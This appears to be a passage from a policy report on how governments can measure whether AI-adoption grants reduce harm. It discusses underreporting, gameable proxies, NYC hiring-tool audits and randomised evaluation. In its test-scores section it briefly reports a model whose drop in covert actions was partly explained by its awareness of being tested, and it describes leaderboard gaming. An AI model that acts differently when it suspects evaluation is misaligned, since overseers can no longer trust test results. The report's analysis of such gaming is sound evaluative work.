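A journalist who saw only the last column would report that incidents rose by half under the good fund and fell by half under the bad one. When incidents are halved, the number of reports falls only if the reporting rate ends up below 40 percent. Any advice that teaches people to notice mistakes could easily push the rate above that.

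China's government has used a scheme like the rival fund's for accidental deaths. From 2004 each province had "death ceilings" for several kinds of accident, and exceeding one could hold back its officials' promotions. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, found the same bunching as in the English ambulance times, with many totals just below the ceiling and few just above it in every category. Real safety work is unlikely to produce such a sharp break at the ceiling, which suggests that officials adjusted the numbers.

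The rule may also have saved some lives. Provinces that applied a similar rule to city officials saw larger falls in accidental deaths, but these are also reported deaths, and city officials who want a promotion have the same reason to underreport them. Deaths are among the hardest harms to hide, since there is a body, a family and usually a certificate. If officials can undercount deaths, a firm can undercount the applicants it wrongly rejects.

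The evidence that giving teams prizes or cash for having no recorded injuries discourages reporting is weaker than people in workplace safety often assume. The US Government Accountability Office (2012), in *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs*, estimated that 22 percent of American manufacturers had programs that rewarded low injury rates. It found little research on their effects, although several experts thought they discouraged reporting. Pransky and colleagues (1999), in *Under-reporting of Work-related Disorders in the Workplace*, interviewed workers at plants where managers were aiming for zero reported injuries. Fewer than 5 percent had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but 30 percent had lost time or needed restricted duties because of one. The study had no similar plants without that goal for comparison, so it can't show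 how much of the underreporting the goal caused.

Lipscomb and colleagues (2013) surveyed about 1,000 apprentice carpenters for *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-related Injuries among Union Carpenters*. Injury reporting was about 50 percent less common where employers disciplined workers over injuries, but it had little connection with reward schemes. The best-supported claim is therefore that punishment suppresses reports, though bonuses may do so too. A fund that takes back its grant after a firm admits to an incident is punishing the firm, even if the fund's managers see repayment as a condition of the grant.

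### Hospitals that report more

In hospitals, more incident reports can accompany better care. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, studied medication errors in eight nursing units and expected to find fewer in the better-led ones, but those units had more detected errors. Edmondson attributed this to nurses there feeling able to talk about mistakes. Eight units is a tiny sample, but *Trends in Healthcare Incident Reporting* (Hutchinson et al., 2009) found a similar pattern in English hospitals. Those with higher reporting rates had better risk-management ratings and staff who described the safety culture more favorably.

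However, they found no clear link with death rates, and neither did Howell and colleagues (2015) in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* A hospital that reports more seems to be more open about its mistakes, and openness ought to help staff prevent them, but these studies don't show that fewer patients die. A government would be wrong to treat a high number of AI reports as proof of safety, but a very low number from a large group of firms should worry it more than a moderate one.

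### A survey that caught the police

England and Wales have counted crime in two ways since the early 1980s. The police record the crimes that people report to them, and interviewers for what is now the Crime Survey ask tens of thousands of people which crimes they experienced in the past year, whether or not they told the police. The survey leaves out murder, because its victims can't be interviewed, and misses people in prisons and care homes, but the police have no stake in its results.

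In the years after 2007, when regular outside audits of police records had ended, police-recorded crime fell roughly twice as fast as comparable crime in the survey. Statisticians suspected the police figures, and in January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority withdrew their official quality mark. Inspectors then reviewed thousands of reports from the public, and *Crime-recording: Making the Victim Count* (Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, 2014) estimated that the police had failed to record 19 percent of the crimes reported to them, more than 800,000 a year. The unrecorded share was about a quarter for sexual offences and a third for violence.

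Police recording then improved, and within several years inspectors estimated that forces were recording more than 90 percent of reported crimes. Recorded violence more than doubled over that period, while the survey showed no such rise. A minister relying only on police figures would have overestimated the earlier fall and later seen a surge in violence that was mostly the result of better recording.

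A similar survey could ask people about AI, but unlike burglary victims, people harmed by AI may not know it. *How Do People Feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, 2025) found that 67 percent of people in the UK said they had encountered some form of AI-related harm at least a few times. Most of this was false information, fraud and deepfakes, which people can see. Few respondents could have known if an AI tool had turned down their rental application.

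An interviewer could instead ask the customers and applicants of supported firms whether a decision had seemed wrong, whether anyone had explained it and whether they had managed to get it changed. These answers would be weak evidence of whether AI was to blame, so someone would have to compare them with the firms' records. A survey would also find few people who had been harmed. If one customer in 1,000 is harmed in a year, a survey of 2,000 customers will find about two of them.

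### What zero incidents can prove

A fund may also want to advertise that its firms had no incidents. Suppose inspectors examine 50 firms thoroughly and find none. If the true harm rate is *p*, and incidents at different firms are independent, the chance that all 50 firms have no incidents that year is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. At a harm rate of 4 percent, that chance is 13 percent, so a year without incidents would not be very surprising even if the fund had achieved nothing.

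To find the highest rate that still fits the result, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and for small *p* the logarithm is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the *rule of three*. With 50 firms it gives 3/50, or 6 percent (the exact figure is 5.8). Even with no incidents among 50 firms, the example fund therefore can't rule out a harm rate of almost 6 percent, which is higher than the 4 percent it started with. The fund would need about 150 firms without an incident to conclude that the rate is probably below 2 percent, and comparing two groups usually takes many more firms.

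The rule assumes that inspectors would have found every incident. If the fund relies on firms to report incidents and they report only 20 percent, zero reports from 50 firms is compatible with a harm rate of about 29 percent. The rule also assumes that the firms don't share a weakness. If 40 of the 50 use the same booking software, a single fault could affect them all, so a year without incidents provides much less evidence than it would if the firms' risks were independent.

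### Harm rate or total harm?

Even a perfect count of incidents can be compared with either the number of firms using AI or the count expected without the fund, and the two comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 firms would use AI without the fund, with a harm rate of 4 percent a year, and that all 1,000 use it with the fund, at 2 percent. The fund halves the harm rate but raises the total by two-thirds, from 12 incidents a year to 20. To keep the total at 12, it would have to cut the rate to 1.2 percent.

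This comparison leaves out the harm that the other 700 firms did before they had AI, when managers also rejected good applicants and clerks sent letters to the wrong address. If the methods that AI replaced would have caused more than eight comparable incidents a year, or about 1.1 per 100 firms, the fund has reduced harm overall. Firms are no better at recording human mistakes than AI mistakes, so a government that wants to make this comparison has to start counting human mistakes before the grants go out.

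A rate per firm can also hide changes in how much each firm uses AI. Suppose a lender's tool made 100 decisions last year, with a 2 percent chance of an incident over the year, and makes 1,000 this year, with a 4 percent chance. The rate per firm has doubled, but the rate per decision has fallen by 80 percent. The rate per decision better shows whether the tool and its supervisors have improved. But as a group, the people the tool makes decisions about are more likely to suffer an incident than last year, unless the extra decisions replaced worse ones.

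When deciding whether to expand or close a program, a government should care most about how total harm compares with what it would have been without the program, including harm from the methods that AI replaced. It can then weigh the difference against the program's benefits. The rate of harm per decision is more useful to the program's managers, because they have more control over how carefully firms use AI than over how many firms want it.

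A fund can also improve its harm rate or its total count of harms by picking easy cases. To lower the rate, it could sign up firms that use AI only for low-risk tasks such as captioning photographs. To lower the total, it could turn away a lender with a risky credit-scoring tool. The lender might well use the tool anyway, without the fund's advice, and any incidents would then be missing from the fund's figures.

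## Which proxies stand closest to harm, and how easily can each be faked?

Fund managers can't rely on incident counts alone, because incidents are too sparse and too easy to suppress, so they also need proxies. These range from the number of firms using AI, which is far from harm, to how staff handle an AI tool's mistakes day to day, which is close to it. However, some proxies that are close to harm may still be easy to fake.

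A good test of a proxy is whether it would still track harm if every firm in the program tried to raise it. To judge this, a manager can work out the easiest way for a firm to improve the number and ask whether a firm that did exactly that would hurt fewer people. For example, a program that counts smoke alarms handed out can raise its count by leaving a crate of them in a lobby, which protects nobody. If the program instead tests alarms in homes without notice, the easiest way for a household to pass is to have an alarm that works.

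The table applies this test to the usual proxies, ordered roughly by distance from harm. The answers are judgements, and the evidence behind them varies a lot.

| Proxy | Cheapest way to raise it | Would that reduce harm? | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | Buy a licence and hardly use it | No | Low, from usage logs |
| People trained | Click through the course, or let a chatbot answer the quiz | No | Low for attendance, moderate for skill |
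| Confidence or trust | Tick a higher box | No | There is usually nothing to check it against |
| Policy or charter | Fill in a free template | Hardly | Minutes to see that it exists, hours to see whether anyone follows it |
| Certificate | Tidy up for the assessor | A little | Minutes to confirm it, a day or more to repeat the assessment |
| Purchased audit | Publish only good results | No | High, because an expert has to redo the work |
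| Test score | Tune the tool to the test | A little | Moderate, with a new test that nobody has seen |
| Observed practice | Check the AI's work more carefully | Yes, if staff can't tell when someone is watching | High, several hours per firm |

### Adopters, trainees and confident managers

Adoption figures are the furthest from harm, and they also depend on who is counting. New York City publishes a yearly list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use. State auditors criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools, according to City & State (2026). A city spokesperson replied that the latest list had a record number of tools. That record could mean that agencies used more AI or that they reported more of what they were already using.

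Training is a closer proxy for harm, because a trained employee might notice a mistake that an untrained one would miss. *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) reports that people who take the free courses in the UK's drive to train 10 million workers can earn a government-backed virtual badge. A badge is easy to count but is weak evidence of what its holder does at work.

The closest evidence on whether AI training works comes from training against phishing, the fake emails that criminals use to steal passwords. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,000 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. The share who fell for them was less than two percentage points lower among trained employees than among untrained ones. A good course on AI might do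 better, but a program shouldn't assume so. It could find out by giving trainees AI outputs with known errors to check before the course and again a few months later.

Confidence is a worse proxy than training, because people can be sincerely wrong about themselves. In an early 2025 experiment by the research group METR, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, when they had actually taken 19 percent longer. The tools have improved a lot since, but the programmers misjudged their own work, and a manager rating the firm's AI safety could misjudge it in the same way. High trust can even be a bad sign, because a clerk who trusts a tool completely will give it top marks in a survey and never catch its errors. Asking clerks anonymously when they last overruled the tool would be more useful.

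### Policies and charters

A written policy can help a firm that means to follow it, but a firm can get one free. Aptem's *AI use and governance charter* (2026), a free template, leaves blanks for the owner's name and the date. Charity Excellence (2026) offers more than 60 free policies, updated for AI where appropriate. These are sensible starting points for a small organisation, but because they are so easy to get, having a policy no longer distinguishes careful firms from careless ones.

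Even public bodies with far more staff than a small firm struggle to put policy into practice. New York State requires its agencies to assess the risks of an AI system, put a person in charge of decisions that affect the public, and check how well the system performs. Public Personnel Law's *New York State needs better oversight* (2025) reports that the state's auditors welcomed these rules but thought them insufficient, because they had found that agencies lacked specific procedures for testing accuracy and fairness.

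Some small firms won't understand what they are signing. The first question in AI Management Essentials, a draft self-assessment tool, is about an "AI systems record". Responding to the UK government's consultation on the tool, the law firm Cripps warned that most small and medium-sized organisations would not know what that is. A manager who guesses "yes" makes the score less accurate without meaning to mislead anyone.

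After the Bhopal disaster, American chemical companies pledged to follow a code called Responsible Care, which for years had no outside checks or penalties. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable non-members. The most likely explanation is that some companies with poor reputations joined to deflect criticism.

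The newest British pledge comes with more support and scrutiny. On 1 December 2026, Manchester Metropolitan University's *New ChallengeAI charter helps SMEs to adopt AI responsibly* (2026) announced the Responsible AI SME Charter for small firms in Greater Manchester. The charter is part of a £12.8 million program to spread AI. Firms attend a funded three-day course on risks such as data protection, transparency and bias. Those that reach the standard get a charter mark to show customers and are audited every year.

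The annual audits are the best part of this design. If auditors read documents, the easiest way for a firm to keep the mark is to fill in a template, but if they pick ten recent decisions at random and ask who checked each one, it is probably to check decisions. Charter firms can also train as auditors, which should let the scheme grow cheaply but could leave firms judging their peers. If no firm has lost the mark after two or three years, the audits are probably too easy.

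### Certificates

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme is the most encouraging precedent for certificates. Since 2014 it has certified organisations with five basic defences against common cyberattacks, such as firewalls, access controls and prompt software updates. The basic certificate costs a small firm a few hundred pounds. The firm answers a questionnaire, and an assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests the firm's computers.

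The government's 2024 evaluation of the scheme reports that organisations with these controls made 92 percent fewer claims on their cyber insurance. But a firm that volunteers for a security certificate probably already took security seriously and would have made fewer claims than other firms even without the certificate.

Certified firms made 8 claims for every 100 made by other firms. If selection explained the whole difference, they must already have been only 8% as likely as other firms to claim before they certified. That seems unlikely, so the controls probably do help. Automatic insurance may also distort the comparison. Many small firms get cyber insurance with their certificate, and a manager who never chose a policy may not think to claim on it.

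Security experts also broadly agree on which defences stop common attacks, so Cyber Essentials can require a short list of them, and an assessor can check whether a firm installed an update within 14 days. An AI certificate would lack this advantage because nobody has a comparable list of safeguards that would prevent most wrongly refused loans.

The best-known AI certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. An assessor checks the firm's management system, which is its procedures for assigning responsibility, assessing risks and correcting problems. A firm can therefore hold a valid certificate and use an inaccurate tool, provided it follows those procedures.

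Older management standards have a longer record. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, matched nearly 1,000 Californian companies and found that adopters of the quality standard ISO 9001 grew faster. Adopters were also more likely to report no injuries eligible for compensation, but their injury costs were no lower. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, found that American factories certified under the environmental standard ISO 14001 spent less time violating air-pollution rules than similar uncertified factories.

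These averages hide big differences between firms with the same certificate. Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, compared factories that used ISO 14001 in daily practice with factories that had implemented it superficially, and the first group had better environmental performance. A customer who saw only the certificate could not have told them apart. The problem could get worse if a government pays for certification, because firms that want only the logo would have more reason to apply.

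### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-documented attempt to make firms buy assurance about AI. Since July 2023, an employer that relies on an automated tool to screen candidates in the city has had to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's *impact ratio* is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

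An impact ratio should be an excellent proxy because it usually comes from decisions about real applicants, but employers decide whether the law applies to them. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates in up to about 310 hours.

The other employers may not have broken the law. Some probably had no such tool, some had decided that their staff didn't rely on it enough for the law to apply, and some may have paid for an audit and hidden it. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". When they wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

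Employers have a good reason to hide a bad result. The city can fine them up to $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 in a year. But a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a federal discrimination case that costs much more. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues found 386 published ratios, and only nine were below 0.8, although auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below that.

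Many employers do publish unflattering figures, so hiding them is only part of the problem. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53 percent had at least one ratio below 0.8. Each audit contains many ratios, which helps reconcile this result with the earlier nine in 386. More worryingly, they found that some audits had little connection with how employers used the tools.

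Auditors who lack enough real applicants may use test data, and in some audits the scores came from a random number generator. Random scores favour no group on average, so such an audit tends to make any tool look fair. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that an employer can also leave out some periods of real data if it discloses the choice. For tools that give scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5 percent could reject nearly all women even if half of them score above the median.

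Missing data matters even more. In 83 percent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose that, in the example above, another 50 applicants had not stated their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150 and their ratio 0.53. If it selected them all, the rate would be 90 out of 150 and the ratio 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation wherever they could and found that, in the worst case, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28 percent if the missing applicants resembled the known ones.

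City officials were poorly equipped to notice any of this. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, has testified that it is not an expert in AI or discrimination. The New York State Comptroller reviewed its work in December 2025, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The department found one problem in 32 published audits, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the state auditors called the city's hotline with questions about hiring tools, 75 percent of their calls never reached the department.

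The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and has since gained staff, money and a research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Stricter enforcement may produce more audits in 2027, but it won't make the random scores or missing data more informative.

Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination. One employer told Wright and colleagues that, to comply, it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in the city. That changed how it hired, but the human recruiters who took over may be more or less fair than the software, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit them.

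### What the UK wants to make measurable

British officials recognise that AI assurance itself needs checking. The UK Government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes a market of more than 524 companies, worth about £1 billion in 2024, whose quality is "currently unclear". No AI assurance certificates came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, though UKAS was running a pilot for firms that certify others against ISO/IEC 42001. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum estimate that up to 38 percent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could lead to harm.

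The government decided to start by developing a profession of AI assessors. A consortium will write a code of ethics for them, define the skills they need, and list the information that clients should give them. Officials thought the market was too young for a scheme to certify assessment methods, and they worried that certifying a method would suggest that experts agreed on it when they did not.

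This is a reasonable order of work, but it starts a long way from harm. A qualified assessor may do a better audit, a better audit may lead a firm to fix its tool, and a fixed tool may hurt fewer people. Each step could fail, so a program that counted qualified assessors, or the money firms spend on assurance, would learn little about whether fewer people were hurt.

The government is also paying for new methods. Its £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund supports research, pilots and prototypes, mainly for highly capable AI systems, according to the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026). In January 2026, ministers gave £10.5 million to the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the country's measurement standards, for a Centre for AI Measurement. Horton describes the centre as a central pillar of the fund. If the £10.5 million comes out of the fund, only £0.5 million is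 left for other projects.

The centre is supposed to develop and validate tools that help organisations find AI risks before they do damage. The laboratory's experience could help with repeatability, meaning whether two assessors get the same result for the same system. In New York, the city found one problem in 32 audits and the state found 17, so repeatability has plenty of room to improve. But repeatability is not enough, because two assessors using the same checklist can agree perfectly on a number that has nothing to do with harm.

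### Test scores

A test score is a closer proxy for harm than a certificate for a management system, because it depends on what the AI does. It is also the proxy that gets gamed most skillfully, because the companies that build AI have the most to gain from high scores and know the most about how to get them.

Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking, asks users to compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models there before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good and their scores had differed only by chance, the best score would typically have been about two standard deviations above the models' true level, so a company that publishes only its best score will look better than it is. Meta also entered a version tuned for conversation, which ranked second, while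 the version it released to the public ranked 32nd.

A model can also behave better in a test than in use. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, trained a model to stop acting covertly against its instructions. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model wrote more often in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and they found that this awareness explained part of the fall.

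Other tests would be poor proxies even if nobody tuned systems to them. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 papers. About 57 percent assessed the model, 43 percent its output, and only 25 percent how people interact with the output (some measures counted more than once). Few of the papers explained how a score related to the harm people experience, or what score should lead someone to change or withdraw the system.

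A small firm rarely builds its own AI, so the test score it reports is usually the vendor's. Two lenders could buy the same credit-scoring tool, with the same excellent score, and have very different harm rates. One might have an employee review every refusal, while the other automatically refuses people whose income the tool has misread.

A fund can make it harder for vendors to tune their products to a test by writing new test cases each year from the work of the firms it funds and keeping them secret until the test. That would cost more than accepting a vendor's score, but many firms use the same few products, so one test could serve hundreds of them.

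### Watching the work

Telling the two lenders apart requires looking at how they use the tool. An inspector could pick recent decisions at random and trace who checked them. Better still, the fund could require grantees to let inspectors plant errors in the normal flow of work, such as an application whose income the AI appears to have misread, and count how many the staff catch before anyone acts on them.

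The share of planted errors that staff catch is a good proxy if staff can't tell which errors are planted. The easiest way to raise it is then to check the AI's work more carefully, which should catch more real errors too. If a firm's catch rate rises from 50 to 70 percent, the planted errors that get through fall from 50 in 100 to 30, a 40 percent reduction. Harm would fall by about as much if the real errors resembled the planted ones and the tool made no more errors than before.

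Evaluators can also detect a change in the catch rate much sooner than a change in incidents. Suppose inspectors visit 100 firms from the example fund, plant 20 errors in each, and find that catch rates have a standard deviation of about 20 points across firms. The average would then have a standard error of 20 ÷ √100, or 2 points, so a 20-point improvement would stand out. The same 100 firms would cause about four incidents a year at the original harm rate and two if the fund had halved it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

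Staff behave differently when they know they are being watched. With electronic sensors on the hand-sanitiser dispensers in a Canadian hospital, Srigley and colleagues (2014) found that staff used the dispensers about three times as often when an auditor was in sight. An inspector who announced a visit would see the firm at its most careful, and planted errors that looked artificial would also put staff on guard.

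If each inspection took a day and cost £500, 100 of them would cost £50,000, or 0.5% of the example fund's £10 million. Inspectors would also have to record how many decisions each firm's AI makes, because total harm depends on both that number and the catch rate.

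## How can a program tell whether it caused the change?

Suppose inspectors plant errors at the example fund's firms before the grants and again a year later, and find that the share staff catch has risen from 50 to 70 percent. Some of that gain may have happened without the grants, because vendors made their tools easier to check or firms learned from their own mistakes. If a group of unfunded firms improved by 15 points over the same year, from 45 to 60 percent, then the grants probably account for only 5 of the funded firms' 20 points.

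That calculation uses unfunded firms to estimate the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened to the funded firms without the program. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how similar the two groups are. *Selection* is the most common reason they differ. Firms that apply for money to adopt AI safely probably care more about safety than firms that don't, and they might have improved by 18 points without the money. In that case the fund's effect is 2 points and the rest is deadweight, as with the Rwandan students who were coming to school anyway.

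*Spillover* happens when a program affects firms outside it. A clerk who learns to check AI outputs at a supported firm may take a job with a competitor. If that competitor is in the comparison group, it improves because of the fund, and the fund's effect looks smaller than it is. Spillover can also make the effect look larger than it is, if supported firms hire the few local people who understand AI and comparison firms get worse as a result.

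### The families that England "turned around"

After riots in parts of England in August 2011, the prime minister promised to turn around the lives of the country's 120,000 most troubled families by 2015. The £448 million Troubled Families programme paid councils up to £4,000 for each family, partly when the council started working with the family and partly when it got results. A council could claim a result if crime, antisocial behaviour and absence from school had fallen by set amounts, or if an adult had moved off benefits into continuous work.

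In June 2015 the government announced that councils had turned around 116,654 of 117,910 families, or 98.9 percent. This figure came from the councils' own claims for payment, according to the National Audit Office's *The Troubled Families programme* (2016). Officials checked 2,367 claims and found 115 invalid, about 5 percent, so invalid claims can't explain much of the reported success.

The way officials defined the success rate explains more. They encouraged councils to work with more families than their quota, in case some failed, but didn't collect the number of failures. A council with a quota of 1,000 that worked with 1,500 families and succeeded with 1,000 would have reported a 100 percent success rate, though its true rate was 67 percent. Councils also didn't have to show that an improvement lasted.

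Even an honest count would not have shown how families would have fared without the program. Families qualified partly because of a recent offence or a bad spell at school, and many bad spells end on their own. The target for youth offending was a fall of a third, so a teenager who committed three offences in one half-year and two in the next met it.

The government also claimed that the programme had saved taxpayers £1.2 billion. Officials found that public services in seven councils spent an average of £11,200 less per family in the year after support than in the year before, and multiplied that saving by 105,671 families. The National Audit Office objected that they had not accounted for the cost of the programme or for savings that would have happened without it. The average saving also varied too widely between councils to extrapolate from with much confidence, from £4,740 in Derbyshire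 to £48,724 in Staffordshire.

*National Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme* (Bewley, George and colleagues, 2016) linked police, benefit, school and social care records for about a quarter of the families, in 56 council areas. It mainly compared participants with families that had fallen just short of qualifying. It used *propensity score matching*, which estimates each family's probability of being in the programme from its recorded history, then compares participants with non-participants who had similar probabilities.

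The evaluators found no consistent evidence that the programme affected employment, benefits, school attendance or child welfare. Many families had improved, but so had similar families outside the programme. A few results looked significant, some good and some bad, but the evaluators had run several hundred tests, and at the usual 5 percent threshold about 15 in every 300 will look significant by chance.

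Democratic Audit's *The Troubled Families Programme* (2016) concluded that the government had wasted hundreds of millions of pounds, which is a stronger conclusion than the evaluation reached. Bewley and colleagues warned against treating their results alone as proof that the programme had no impact, because they had incomplete records and some families were still receiving support when the outcomes were measured. But a separate analysis of survey data also found no systematic effect, and the 98.9 percent figure did not measure what the programme had caused.

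The second phase, from 2015 to 2020, looks better. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *National evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme 2015-2020* (2019) again used a matched comparison group and reported these differences up to two years after families joined.

| Outcome | Comparison group | Programme group |
|---|---|---|
| Children in care | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Juveniles convicted | 4.6% | 3.9% |
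| Juveniles given a custodial sentence | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Adults given a custodial sentence | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Adults claiming Jobseeker's Allowance | 10.5% | 9.3% |

The ministry estimated that each pound spent brought £2.28 of benefits, or £1.94 without the effect on Jobseeker's Allowance. Care and prison are so expensive that keeping even eight children in 1,000 out of care is worth a lot of money, and the estimate therefore depends on small differences between groups that nobody assigned at random. Families in the comparison group may have received other help, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. The groups may also have differed in unrecorded ways, which could bias the result in either direction.

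Some results were not encouraging. Adult convictions and the number of children officially "in need" showed no significant difference, and more children in the programme were on child protection plans during part of the first 18 months. The ministry suggested that its staff were uncovering problems that others had missed. That is plausible, for the same reason that a good AI fund might see more incident reports, but a ministry could offer the same explanation for almost any bad result.

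The two evaluations don't contradict each other, because the second phase supported a wider range of families, had longer follow-up and benefited from lessons about the first phase's data problems. The programme probably reduced a few rare and costly outcomes in its later years and made little measurable difference to others. Ministers kept counting families until the programme closed in March 2025, when the UK government's annual report, *Supporting Families* (2025), credited it with helping 858,179 families achieve lasting improvements. Researchers who tried to find out what the extra money from 2022 had achieved judged a full impact evaluation unfeasible because councils didn't record their spending in a usable form (Department for Education, *Supporting Families Spend evaluation research report*).

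### A trial that ran out of applicants

The UK planned a randomised trial of an AI grant in 2024 and had to abandon it. The Flexible AI Upskilling Fund offered small and medium-sized firms in professional and business services, such as accountants and advertising agencies, up to half the cost of AI training for their staff. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had £7.4 million for the grants and £150,000 for the evaluation. The grant money came from a Treasury fund for testing what works in the labour market, and the fund required a robust measure of the causal effect.

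According to DSIT's *Evaluation of the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund* (2026), which the research company Ipsos carried out, officials assumed that 1 percent of eligible firms would apply, giving 4,000 applications. They planned to fund 2,000 firms, train about 4,300 employees, and measure the effect by comparing applicants with and without a grant.

| | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 4,000 | 553 |
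| Firms approved | 2,000 | 327 |
| Firms that claimed their grant | | 181 |
| Grants paid | £7.4 million | £381,096 |

The sector has about 568,000 small and medium-sized firms, and roughly one in 1,000 applied to the fund, even after DSIT extended the deadline by six weeks. A trial with so few applicants could not have detected a realistic effect, so DSIT dropped it. The fund paid out about 5 percent of its budget, an average of £2,100 per firm that claimed. Its evaluation budget equaled nearly 40 percent of the grants.

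Many firms that stayed away said they had not heard of the fund. Others said they couldn't afford their half of the cost, found the form too long for a small grant, or struggled to find a suitable course from an accredited provider. The extension put some firms off because, by the time they heard back, the course was no longer available or the project that needed it had moved on.

Ipsos found several signs of deadweight. In its survey of successful applicants, 44 percent had already invested in AI training in the previous year, and 42 percent had a course in mind before they applied. Of the employees picked for training, 64 percent had received other AI training within a year. Some successful firms said they would have bought the training anyway. Some firms that were rejected or never applied paid for it themselves, and they are the fund's closest evidence of what would have happened without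 it. Ipsos concluded that the fund had reached many firms already committed to AI training.

These figures are shaky because only 73 firms, or 22 percent, answered the employer survey. Of the firms that replied, 95 percent intended to claim their grant, but only 55 percent of all successful firms claimed theirs. The firms that replied were evidently keener than the rest, so the true share with earlier training may be lower than 44 percent.

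Spillover was part of the fund's rationale. DSIT argued that small firms train too little because competitors poach trained staff, and a poached employee takes the benefit of the training to a firm outside the program. Several applicants wanted the training so that they could teach their own clients about AI. A comparison with unfunded firms would count none of these benefits to others, and would understate the program's effect if the clients were among the unfunded firms.

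The evaluation so far covers the fund's design, its delivery and a baseline. HM Treasury's *Labour Markets Evaluation and Pilots (LMEP) Fund* says that an impact evaluation is under way and should report in 2027. It will use national business records to look at productivity, and will also cover training, adoption and employee outcomes such as pay and confidence. With 181 firms that mostly bought short courses, productivity would have to rise by an implausibly large amount to stand out from normal variation. Even a clear result would be little evidence about safety. Just over half of the surveyed firms planned training in AI ethics and governance, but none of the evaluation's seven questions asks whether firms use AI more carefully or harm fewer people.

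Low take-up has prevented other projects in the same Treasury fund from measuring their effects. Researchers had to abandon a randomised trial of personnel advice for small firms, and a pilot of rent support for young people drew too few participants for any quantitative evaluation. A trial on the job site Indeed went ahead because it only varied which users saw a badge about flexible hours on job adverts, so nobody had to sign up. It produced a useful result, finding no significant rise in applications.

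### Five ways to build a comparison

**A lottery among applicants.** Suppose 3,000 firms apply to the example fund for 1,000 grants. The managers reject any that are ineligible or clearly unable to do the work, then draw the winners at random from the rest. A year later they measure the same outcome in every firm that entered the draw. Because chance decided who won, the two groups should be alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded, such as how much the owner cares about safety. The comparison also accounts for deadweight, since the share of losers who do the safety work at their own expense shows what share of winners would have done it without a grant.

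Managers must keep every winner of the draw in the winners' group, including firms that never use the grant. In DSIT's fund, 45 percent of firms failed to claim. If managers drop such firms, they are comparing the most organised winners with all the losers. They also have to keep measuring the losers, who may have lost interest. They could do this by making a later inspection a condition of entering the draw.

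When a fund has more good applicants than grants, and its scores are partly luck, choosing between the 1,000th firm and the 1,001st is already close to a lottery. This weakens the objection that giving out public money by lottery is unfair. Managers could still award grants directly to the few outstanding applications and draw lots among the rest.

A fund with enough money for every firm can't run an ordinary lottery, but it can randomise their start dates. If half of the 1,000 firms start in January and half start a year later, the later starters are the comparison group for the first year. This is easier to defend than a lottery because no firm is refused. However, it can only measure effects that appear within that year, and firms that know help is coming may put off safety work until it arrives, which would make the program look better than it is.

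Bewley and colleagues used families who joined the Troubled Families programme later as a second comparison group, and the UK government's *Supporting Families Programme evaluation 2015 to 2020* (2022) describes a waiting-list comparison for the later phase. DSIT could have salvaged a small trial by comparing firms with others that joined later, but it didn't have time because firms had to finish their training and claim by March 2025.

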